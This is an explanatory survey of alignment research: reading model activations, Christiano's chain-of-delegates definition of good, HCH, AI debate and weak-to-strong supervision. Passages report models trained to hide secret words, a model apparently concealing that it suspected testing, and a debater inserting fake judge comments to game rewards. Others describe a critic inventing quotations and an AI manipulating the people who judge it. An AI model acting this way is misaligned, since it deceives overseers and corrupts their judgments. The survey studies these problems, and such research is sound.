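Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make a model less dependent on its evaluator's weaknesses by describing those weaknesses to it. They gave a small language model one-digit sums with a proposed answer and trained it to say whether the answer was right. The model received one point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. A label in the prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers changed the label to describe an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a kind that hadn't appeared in training.

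With that label, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method worked in six of the nine training runs and failed in the other three. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on political writing labelled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training data had no labels. The original model, which had not seen the slanted writing, scored 82.0%.

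In the first experiment, the researchers could calculate the reward because they knew the right answer to every sum. In the second, they relied on an AI judge from the same family as the model that wrote the training examples, so Harris and colleagues treat those results with caution. To use the method in the SmartVault, developers would ask the reporter to answer as if its evaluator knew everything the machine knows. But they would have no verdicts from such an evaluator on the hard plans, so the reporter might learn to say what people imagine the evaluator would say.

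### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. The roughly one million training examples were questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. This last task needs no human judgement, so its answers contain no human errors for the models to learn.

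Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which had been trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, a model might give hints about the word "gold" without ever saying it. The oracles identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

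Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, do without questions and labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the original is h and the rebuilt version is ĥ, training reduces the squared distance

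‖h − ĥ‖².

The idea is that a description must contain real information if another model can rebuild the activation from it. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings by other means.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training never penalises a false claim if the second model can rebuild the activation equally well with it. A description could correctly mention a diamond and wrongly add that it is in Paris, and the second model might have learned to ignore the city. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such descriptions pick out an activation without explaining it, as a fingerprint identifies a person without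 revealing their character. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but a much simpler method was better at classifying the same activations.

More training doesn't reliably fix this either. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reported that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether such descriptions reveal a model's unstated knowledge, show that a hint has misled it, or expose something it has made up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some it could get worse with further training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on the activations of secret-keeping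 models can develop blind spots for particular concepts, although an auditor would want them to find those models' secrets. The auditor may not be able to detect this from an oracle's stated confidence, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that it can fail to reflect uncertainty in the activations.

A reader of activations may also do something close to human simulation, by inferring what text the model was processing and answering from that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites evidence that a system can solve existing tests from the conversation alone, and that readers often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. Tests with secret words partly address this, because the words never appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that concealed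 the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and the descriptions contained the word at between 14% and 27% of the positions examined. But these models give hints, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that someone can sometimes guess the word from them.

None of this work shows that a reporter is a direct translator in cases humans can't check. The secret-word tests come closest, because a reporter that only predicted what a person would conclude from a model's denial wouldn't name the word. But people already understand the word "moon", and the researchers knew which word each model was hiding, so they could tell whether a method worked. In the SmartVault, the fact the owner needs may be spread over millions of the machine's variables in a pattern that matches no human concept, and nobody knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in interpreting networks. When the translation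 is more complicated than the network itself, a reporter can easily make up the structure its examiners hope to find.

If they had to use present methods, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator reports what the owner would believe from the camera, so a reporter that contradicts the camera has probably learned something other than simulating her. If every reporter said the diamond was safe, they might all be direct translators or all be human simulators.

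## A chain of wiser delegates as the definition of good

The SmartVault's owner could learn from truthful answers to narrow questions whether she will be alive and well tomorrow, but not whether a two-hundred-year plan is good. To judge the plan, she would need facts that nobody can yet explain to her and concepts she doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally.

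The appendix "Indirect normativity: defining a utility function" describes a way to define a good action when the owner can't judge the distant future. She can still judge which version of herself tomorrow she would rather leave her decisions to. That person can choose a delegate for the day after, who can choose another, until the chain reaches somebody who understands the plan. An action today is good to the extent that the last delegate likes it. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a rough illustration of why narrow answers might be enough, and don't claim that it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

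### The fed self and the hungry self

Suppose that today's owner, H₀, has an AI that is deciding whether to lock the door tonight. Tomorrow's owner will be H₁ if it does and a slightly different person, H₁′, if it doesn't. H₀ asks the AI what happens to each of them and learns that H₁ has eaten and H₁′ has missed a meal, so she would rather delegate to H₁. She bases this choice only on how much she likes what happened to each of them in a day, without trying to calculate what either will eventually do with the authority she hands over.

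In the full procedure, H₀ picks her favourite from all the people she could delegate to in all the futures the AI is considering. This will usually be a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who resemble her. But she could pick someone else if she were about to die or thought the other person would decide more wisely, and she could even pick a machine. For a hard choice, two AI systems could debate whom she should pick, using narrow questions to back up their predictions.

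H₁ then picks H₂ from the same set of futures. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict what she would say. It does the same for H₃, H₄ and so on for a long time, and then takes the action that it predicts the final delegate will like most.

### How new opinions enter the standard

Suppose the AI could mine a distant moon where something grows in the ice, or leave it alone. H₀ has no idea whether the growth matters. She delegates to H₁, a version of herself who has eaten, slept and kept her friends. H₁ is much the same person, but she can choose her successor, and she prefers an H₂ who spends the next day with a good biology teacher to one who spends it watching advertisements. A year later, H₃₆₅ can follow arguments about which living things can be harmed, and she picks a successor who will hear the best case against her own view.

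After nearly fourteen years, H₅₀₀₀ has a concept for what the growth is doing. H₀ has no word for it and wouldn't understand an explanation. H₅₀₀₀ thinks destroying the growth would be terrible. If the chain ended with her, leaving the moon alone would be the better action today, although H₀ never formed an opinion about it.

Carlsmith's galaxy Joe also has concepts that the actual Joe lacks, but he appears all at once, and Joe can only accept or reject him. In the chain, each delegate only has to assess someone who differs from her by at most a day, and she knows something about how that person came to be because she can ask. H₅₀₀₀ may differ from H₀ as much as galaxy Joe differs from Joe, but someone has approved each step.

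### What the AI has to predict

No AI could predict in detail what H₅₀₀₀ will think about the moon, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect one to. They think the AI mostly needs to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and use these once people have worked out what they want.

Uncertainty favours waiting, as a small example shows. Suppose the last delegate will want one of three things done with a distant galaxy, each equally likely, and that the right one is worth 10 and the others 0. If the AI picks one now, the expected value is 10/3 ≈ 3.3. If it leaves the galaxy untouched until the delegate decides, and the delay loses a tenth of the value, the expected value is 9.

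*Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital entry from Christiano's writings on AI control, defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. To guide an AI, that process need only be as wise as the AI itself. If the AI can't foresee that he would like some wonderful consequence of an action, that consequence can't affect what the AI does, however wise the process is. A process that can judge today's actions may therefore be easier to specify than one to which people would entrust the whole future.

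The chain still depends on large assumptions. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans to gain influence, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide. Waiting could be a serious handicap if a rival AI were seizing resources. They hope an equally capable AI could match the rival, because the rival would have to reason about a similar chain, in which it gains resources for future copies of itself, which gain more for later copies. The owner's AI would have to do the same reasoning and also understand what she means by being safe.

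### The definition of 2012

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had already defined a goal for an AI by a process of reflection, but the person doing the reflecting was imaginary. It described a program that simulated a person's mind and gave the person a powerful computer and an extremely long time to think. The AI's goal depended on what the program would eventually output. Christiano claimed only that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that was "not terrible", because pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

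The AI could reason about the program's likely output without running it, much as people can already guess that someone who thought for centuries wouldn't ask for a world of paperclips. One early reader welcomed the idea but asked how clever the simulated person had to be, since the scheme would fail with a village fool. Another thought people should try to solve the problem themselves, and compared the proposal to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to fixing global warming. A third worried that the AI might influence the simulated person into defining a goal that was easy to achieve. Although the person would be hypothetical, the AI's behaviour could still affect their conclusions if they thought about what it would do. One suggested precaution was to give the simulation no input from the AI.

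After the 2021 report came out, Wei Dai asked Christiano why he had changed the definition. Christiano replied that an AI able to gain power in the real world might be unable to reason about such an abstract program, as Dai had pointed out in 2012. He was also concerned, though less so, that the simulated people would be very unlike real ones and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. The newer definition relies on tasks that should be easier for the AI, namely simple predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway.

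Dai wasn't sure that they would be easier. An AI that wants power only needs to predict likely futures, but the chain might lead to a delegate in a very unlikely one. Christiano answered that he wanted delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, because very alien people would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. Ideally, no delegate could look around and conclude that she existed only to help define the AI's goal. Dai also asked how the AI could get the last delegate's opinion about today's choice when she would be busy with her own life. If it put a copy of her in a virtual room and explained the situation, the copy would know that her world wasn't real. Christiano replied that the AI should ask each delegate only what she wants her own future to look like.

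### Consulting copies of oneself

In 2016, Christiano described another way to improve a person's judgement, using many copies of her instead of many days. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, without end. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", which is recursive like the process. Christiano called it the best precise model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he saw problems with it.

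On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes explained the underlying idea that a good answer to a question is the one a person would give if they had thought more and had more resources. A planner asked whether the city should close its port might split the question among three copies of herself, asking one how far the sea will rise, another what the sea walls would cost and the third who would have to move. If every copy also asks three questions, there are 3 copies at the first level, 9 at the second and 59,049 at the tenth, and none of them has to think for long.

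HCH avoids one danger of the chain, because every copy starts as the same person and nobody drifts from her original values over the years. But the copies share her blind spots. If she tends to forget people who don't vote, so do all 59,049 copies at the tenth level. And some questions may not divide into easier parts. One copy will eventually have to say how much a resident of 2076 counts compared with a resident today, and she may know no more about this than the planner did.

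Christiano hoped that the process would amount to one person thinking for a very long time, but said nobody knew whether it would. He also thought the phrase "a human thinking 10,000 years" was unclear, and regarded HCH as one way to make it precise. The two proposals can be combined, since a delegate in the chain may hand a question to a digital process of this kind. She would then be responsible for judging whether the question suits it.

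### Errors over many links

Each delegate can make a slightly bad choice, and the chain is long. Suppose that each choice has a 1% chance of sending the chain somewhere bad and that no later delegate ever corrects it. After a year of daily choices, the probability that the chain is still on course is

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.03.

If the chance of error is only 0.1%, the probability is about 0.69 after one year and 0.03 after ten.

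These figures change completely if later delegates can repair mistakes. Let e be the daily chance that a sound chain goes wrong and r the daily chance that a faulty one recovers. In the long run, as many chains go wrong each day as recover, so the probability p that a chain is sound satisfies

e × p = r × (1 − p), and therefore p = r/(e + r).

With e = 1% and r = 10%, p is about 91%, however long the chain gets. Delegates can repair mistakes they notice, such as a lost friendship or a false belief about biology. If a mistake has changed what a delegate cares about, she may see nothing to repair, so r may be close to zero.

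Christiano and colleagues compare the process to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets of water by hand. They consider the risk reasonable and practically unavoidable, because people without AI also make choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow. Without AI, people's hope of eventually reaching good conclusions would depend on the same sequence of small steps, and people with AI can take those steps just as cautiously. If future people can't work out what is good even with better tools and many generations to try, Christiano and colleagues see little hope for any other method.

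The comparison with ordinary life is fair for someone who chooses between two or three plausible versions of herself tomorrow. It is weaker when an AI searches through thousands, because an error in H₀'s judgement may be part of why one version looks best, as with the best-looking plan on a long list. Christiano and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They suggest that H₀ might prefer to delegate to someone drawn at random from many acceptable people if her favourite was unusually likely to choose badly.

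### Delegates who disagree

Even without such a lottery, H₀ chooses a probability distribution over possible people rather than one definite H₁, because the AI doesn't know exactly how tomorrow will go. In the simplest extension of the procedure, the AI picks the next distribution by how highly a random member of the current one would rate it on average. Christiano and colleagues say that combining the ratings isn't straightforward, though they believe it can be done.

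For example, suppose that 90% of H₀'s possible successors want the next delegate to study medicine and 10% want her to study music. The first group rates medicine 1 and music 0. The second group, which either cares more or just uses bigger numbers, rates music 20 and medicine 0. Medicine has an average rating of 0.9 and music has 2, so music wins. If the AI first rescales everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1, medicine wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

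Narrow questions can't settle which scale is right. H₀ could specify one before the chain starts, but she would then be deciding how much intensity of feeling should count, a question she might have wanted to leave to a wiser delegate. The same problem arises at each link, so a choice made at the beginning might greatly change where the chain ends.

### An agent that shapes its judges

The AI's actions affect which people come to exist, and the standard depends on what those people like. Someone has to decide whether to count the preferences a person has before the AI influences her or the ones she has afterwards. If only the earlier preferences count, the AI gains nothing by manipulating her, but it also ignores everything she learns later. If only the later ones count, the AI can create preferences that are easy to satisfy. The chain is a compromise in which the earlier person chooses whose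 later preferences count.

Her choice can go wrong because narrow answers don't reveal every kind of influence. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "he picked at random" as an answer, because Alice has no better explanation. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain makes him say "Paris", telling her that he learned it at school would plainly be false. Bob's ordinary behaviour is full of details like the 7, which nobody expects to have explained. An attacker could use them to push him gradually towards new values. A virus that changed a person's long-term values but had few short-term effects would be equally hard to notice.

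Christiano and colleagues would protect H₀ from manipulation in the same way as the man converted to paperclips, by comparing her possible future selves. If someone else is planning to manipulate her, the AI must also consider what that person could have done instead. The AI may know that an attacker exists without being able to list the attacker's possible moves. The researchers consider it plausible, but far from certain, that general reasoning about the attacker would be enough.

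The AI itself could also manipulate the owner's future selves, since it may find it easier to make them content with little than to earn resources in a competitive economy. Suppose that under plan A it earns the resources, and the people in the resulting world rate it 7 out of 10. Under plan B it earns no resources and makes people cheerful about that, so they rate their world 9. If people rate only their own world, plan B counts as the better plan.

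The proposed remedy separates the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. A delegate from world A might rate A at 7 and B at 2, and the cheerfulness of the people in B would no longer raise B's score. But every delegate comes from a future the AI has considered. If H₀ chose the well-fed, cheerful person from world B, that person might still rate B at 9 and A at 5. The separation therefore works only if the chain hasn't already passed to someone the AI has manipulated.

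It also creates a problem for a delegate with regrets. Suppose H₃₀₀ finds that the AI has no way to get her food for the night. She would prefer that it had acted differently months earlier, and the AI needs to take this into account when it chooses today. But if it chooses differently, H₃₀₀ will never exist, at least not with the same history and perhaps not with the same children. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano conceded that a delegate might hide her regrets for this reason, and that he didn't know how to deal with it. More generally, delegates might look for signs that a future is their own and favour it. If they all did this, the AI would lose its incentive to gather resources for them, because no delegate would say that another world was better.

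### Reflection in unfamiliar conditions

The chain can fail without any manipulation if people reason badly in unfamiliar conditions. Wei Dai doubts that human reflection is safe in such conditions. He has argued that people's deeper principles don't settle their moral views, which depend heavily on their surroundings, particularly on how people around them gain status. Someone whose group rewards her for never changing her mind could use her turn in the chain to pick a delegate who shares her present opinions and has promised to keep them, and every later delegate could do the same. The delegates would then stop learning, even though no one had made a factual mistake.

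Christiano and colleagues assume that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. In their view, rapid technological change would create risks from new conditions, such as the strange air that slowly drives people mad, even if AI systems behaved well. They think these risks are easier to handle than manipulation because no clever opponent is looking for weaknesses. An AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to introduce changes slowly. But slower change would do little to help someone whose familiar surroundings already discourage her from thinking.

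Another critic argued more broadly that "human values" can't mean the result of an idealised process of reflection, because people can already describe ways in which such a process might fail, for example through social pressure or because the setting gradually warps the people in it. If H₅₀₀₀ had lost her reason in bad air and wanted the moon destroyed, we would say that she was wrong about the moon, which such a definition doesn't allow.

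A defender could add conditions to the definition so that only a chain of sane, unpressured people counts, but someone would then have to choose those conditions. The objection no longer applies if the chain is only a provisional test of what is good, as Dai suggested idealisation might be.

### Steps that ratify one another

Christiano takes a similar view in his reply to Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that it is a useful heuristic to say something is good to the extent that an idealised version of him would judge it good, but agreed that this doesn't really work as a definition. The heuristic is most useful when people are in a poor position to think, for example when they are fighting off a catastrophe or competing with one another. They may then be able to describe better conditions for thinking and trust the people who would live in them.

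Carlsmith had objected that many procedures of reflection could each produce someone who approves of that same procedure. Christiano hoped to avoid this by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". A person removes one obvious obstacle to thinking well, then decides from that slightly better position what to change next. Another reader of the essay suggested that someone who is cold and exhausted while working on a hard philosophical problem should first get warm and sleep. With more time and money, they might fly in experts and hold a conference. The reader had no strong reason to believe that the later self would always do better, but observed that people who think their current ideas are perfect tend not to attend philosophy conferences.

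Small steps let H₀ rely on judgements she can make, and they give each delegate a chance to stop. They don't guarantee that different sequences of steps reach the same result. Christiano expected the heuristic to lose its value quickly once people had fixed the most urgent and obvious problems, because they would then face hard questions about which idealisations are best.

Christiano also conceded that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgements. A person has conflicting desires, and different ways of improving their thinking could favour different ones. A month of silence might strengthen a man's desire to write a book and weaken his desire to see his children. Christiano thought the problem was easier to see in groups, where early steps can change the balance of power. If the city gave its residents a year of evening classes before they voted on closing the port, most would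 probably call that an improvement. But those who work nights would miss the classes, and the people who attended would have more influence over what the city did next.

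## Debate and weak supervision as trials of a less capable judge

The first person in the chain may have to choose between two successors whom she can't compare unaided. Christiano and colleagues suggested that two AI systems could help her by debating the choice. Nobody could check whether she then chose well, because nobody knows which successor is better. Researchers have therefore tested how well a weak judge chooses with this kind of help on questions whose right answers are known.

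### Narrowing a claim to a single step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, a zero-sum game in which two copies of a system receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns, doubting that any further statement would change the judge's mind. They follow one line of argument, each attacking the other's weakest point, instead of listing everything in favour of each place. Irving and colleagues hoped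 that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, in which case honesty would be the best way to win.

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers, which shows how a debate can shrink a large claim to a small one. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which.

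| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 (7 primes) | 4 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 (3 primes) | 1 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 (2 primes) | 1 | 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 (1 prime) | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up and then test one number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the roughly 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds and still ends with a single number. Bob needs far more ability than the judge, because he has to know in every round which half is wrong.

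### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally and the number of turns is also polynomial. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows only as a power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set of problems that need only modest memory, however long they take. These include counting primes, which needs only a running total, and perfect play in any board game that must end within a moderate number of moves.

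If H is the judge, q the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements, Alice can win when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

In words, Alice has a winning statement at every turn, whatever Bob replies. With no statements, the judge can answer only the questions he could answer alone. With one statement from Alice, he can check a solution he couldn't find himself, as in satisfiability. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debates of this form can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

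*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needn't read the whole transcript. For any problem that debate can decide, in some version of the debate the number of points he must look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles that number.

Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move, and a judge who applies H without error. They listed reasons why people might judge less reliably, including a tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

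### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human judges and debaters. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, and neither debater can tell which step is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he knows at least one step must be wrong, but the rules require him to challenge a particular step. If only one is wrong and he picks at random, the judge will find no error 999 times out of 1,000. To beat Alice, Bob would have to solve a much harder problem than she did.

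*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the honest debater can win with limited computing power. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out a drawback, which is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For example, a system that had written a large piece of software would need to document every part so fully that a reviewer had no questions left.

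Their own protocol keeps the debate short by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each step is. Alice must then pick a step where she thinks his figure is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If Bob rates each of her 1,000 steps 99.9% likely, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

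0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The dishonest prover's conclusion now looks doubtful. To defend it, she would have to show that one of Bob's figures is badly wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the error is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

An honest prover can lose in the same way. Even if all 1,000 steps are true and Alice can prove any one of them, raising a single figure from 99.9% to 100% barely changes the 37%. The protocol guarantees her a win only if she has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't much affect the conclusion. An argument about software with many overlapping tests may be stable, since doubt about any single test barely weakens it. A case for closing the city's port based on a long series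 of forecasts would probably not be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some truths. They think people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when each step rests on an imprecise human judgement.

An earlier version of their paper defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

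### Debaters who have to learn their judge

In these theorems the debaters know exactly how the judge will respond to any argument, but real debaters would have to find out. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who face a series of questions. For each one, the debaters propose an answer, argue about it and then hear the judge's verdict, but they never learn the true answer.

In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer has two possible arguments. If he uses the good one, the judge gives the true answer whatever the responder says. If he uses the bad one, the judge repeats the responder's reply. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the responder then echoes him, the judge confirms the wrong answer, and the proposer has no reason to change it. If the responder always contradicts him,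 he makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the truth. Telling the responder to minimise her worst-case losses doesn't stop her from echoing, because against a proposer who is always right she loses every round whatever she does.

Having debaters contradict each other doesn't always help. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge would accept make at most one mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers some experimental support for cooperation. In its experiments, two AI advisers resolved their disagreement step by step instead of competing. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

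Lechner and colleagues also study a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Let d be the most mistakes the best learner would make with a faultless judge. They prove that if k verdicts are wrong, there are cases where every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes. They also give a strategy for cooperating debaters that leads to at most 16dk mistakes on average.

In ordinary learning, the learner sees the answer after each attempt. If 1% of those answers are wrong, its error rate eventually falls to about 1%. In a debate where d is 10, the same rate of wrong verdicts could leave the learner with an error rate of roughly 10%. These are worst cases, and a real judge's mistakes may do less harm. Still, it is risky to assume that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce an equally accurate system.

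### Judges who could not see the text

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and one of them argued for a false label. They took turns revealing pixels, and the classifier saw only those. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% if not. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

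In later reading comprehension experiments, the judge had to answer a question about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. Researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that experiments in 2023 and 2024 found judges more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had models practise against each other and tested them on 433 such questions. Practice raised a debater's win rate against other versions from 31% to 67%, and judges became more accurate. Consultants who practised mostly learned to repeat their quotations.

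The debaters in these experiments had an information advantage over the judge because they had read the story. A judge shown the right passage can often see the answer for himself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate shrank when judges could also read the text. They infer that part of the earlier gain came from having someone find the evidence.

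### Judges who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges all the information, so the judges were at a disadvantage only in competence. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the first model defended its own answer without a critic. No model had to argue against its own assessment, so consultancy was a fairer baseline than in the earlier studies.

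Judges were scored on how well they recognised right answers and wrong ones, with equal weight given to each. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In one of these, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, debate had no detectable effect. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis. Still, it suggests that before relying on debate, an overseer should find out whether the critic knows better than the judge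 and whether the judge will check what the critic says.

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people as judges for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. In the basic experiment, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

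The debate group's improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its participants started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores is also weaker evidence than it seems from the before-and-after figures, because with roughly a hundred people in each group, a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

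Combining several people's judgements helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and took a vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as a remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear, and these results offer some support for that suggestion.

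AI judges did worse. Without any prior belief added to their instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more AI judges to a panel didn't significantly help. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer. This is some evidence against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

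### Training against a critic

These studies tested what a judge decides after one debate. But debate was originally a training method, which gives the debaters thousands of chances to discover what will fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics with a smaller model as its judge. In the simplest version, the model, called Alice, submitted a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it.

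Alice's rewards kept rising, but after a while her answers got worse. She had learned to insert comments imitating the judge and declaring the solution correct. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, Bob, who was the same model with different instructions and earned whatever share of the reward Alice didn't. The judge now remained about as accurate as before, and Alice's answers stayed close to their best level. That best level was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

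(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference.

Bob also exploited the judge's weaknesses. In early trials his criticisms grew longer, and he won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, which also limited how well he could explain a subtle error. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he got no reward for it. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and the judge accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts it. They still find their results encouraging. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

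### A strong student with a weak teacher

Debate helps the judge, but researchers also study how much a strong model can learn from the flawed labels of a weak supervisor that has no help. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained a model of about GPT-4's ability on labels from a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that the student surprisingly did better than its teacher, even though its training rewarded it only for matching the teacher's labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

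They measure it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and the best possible one, a share of 0.5. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

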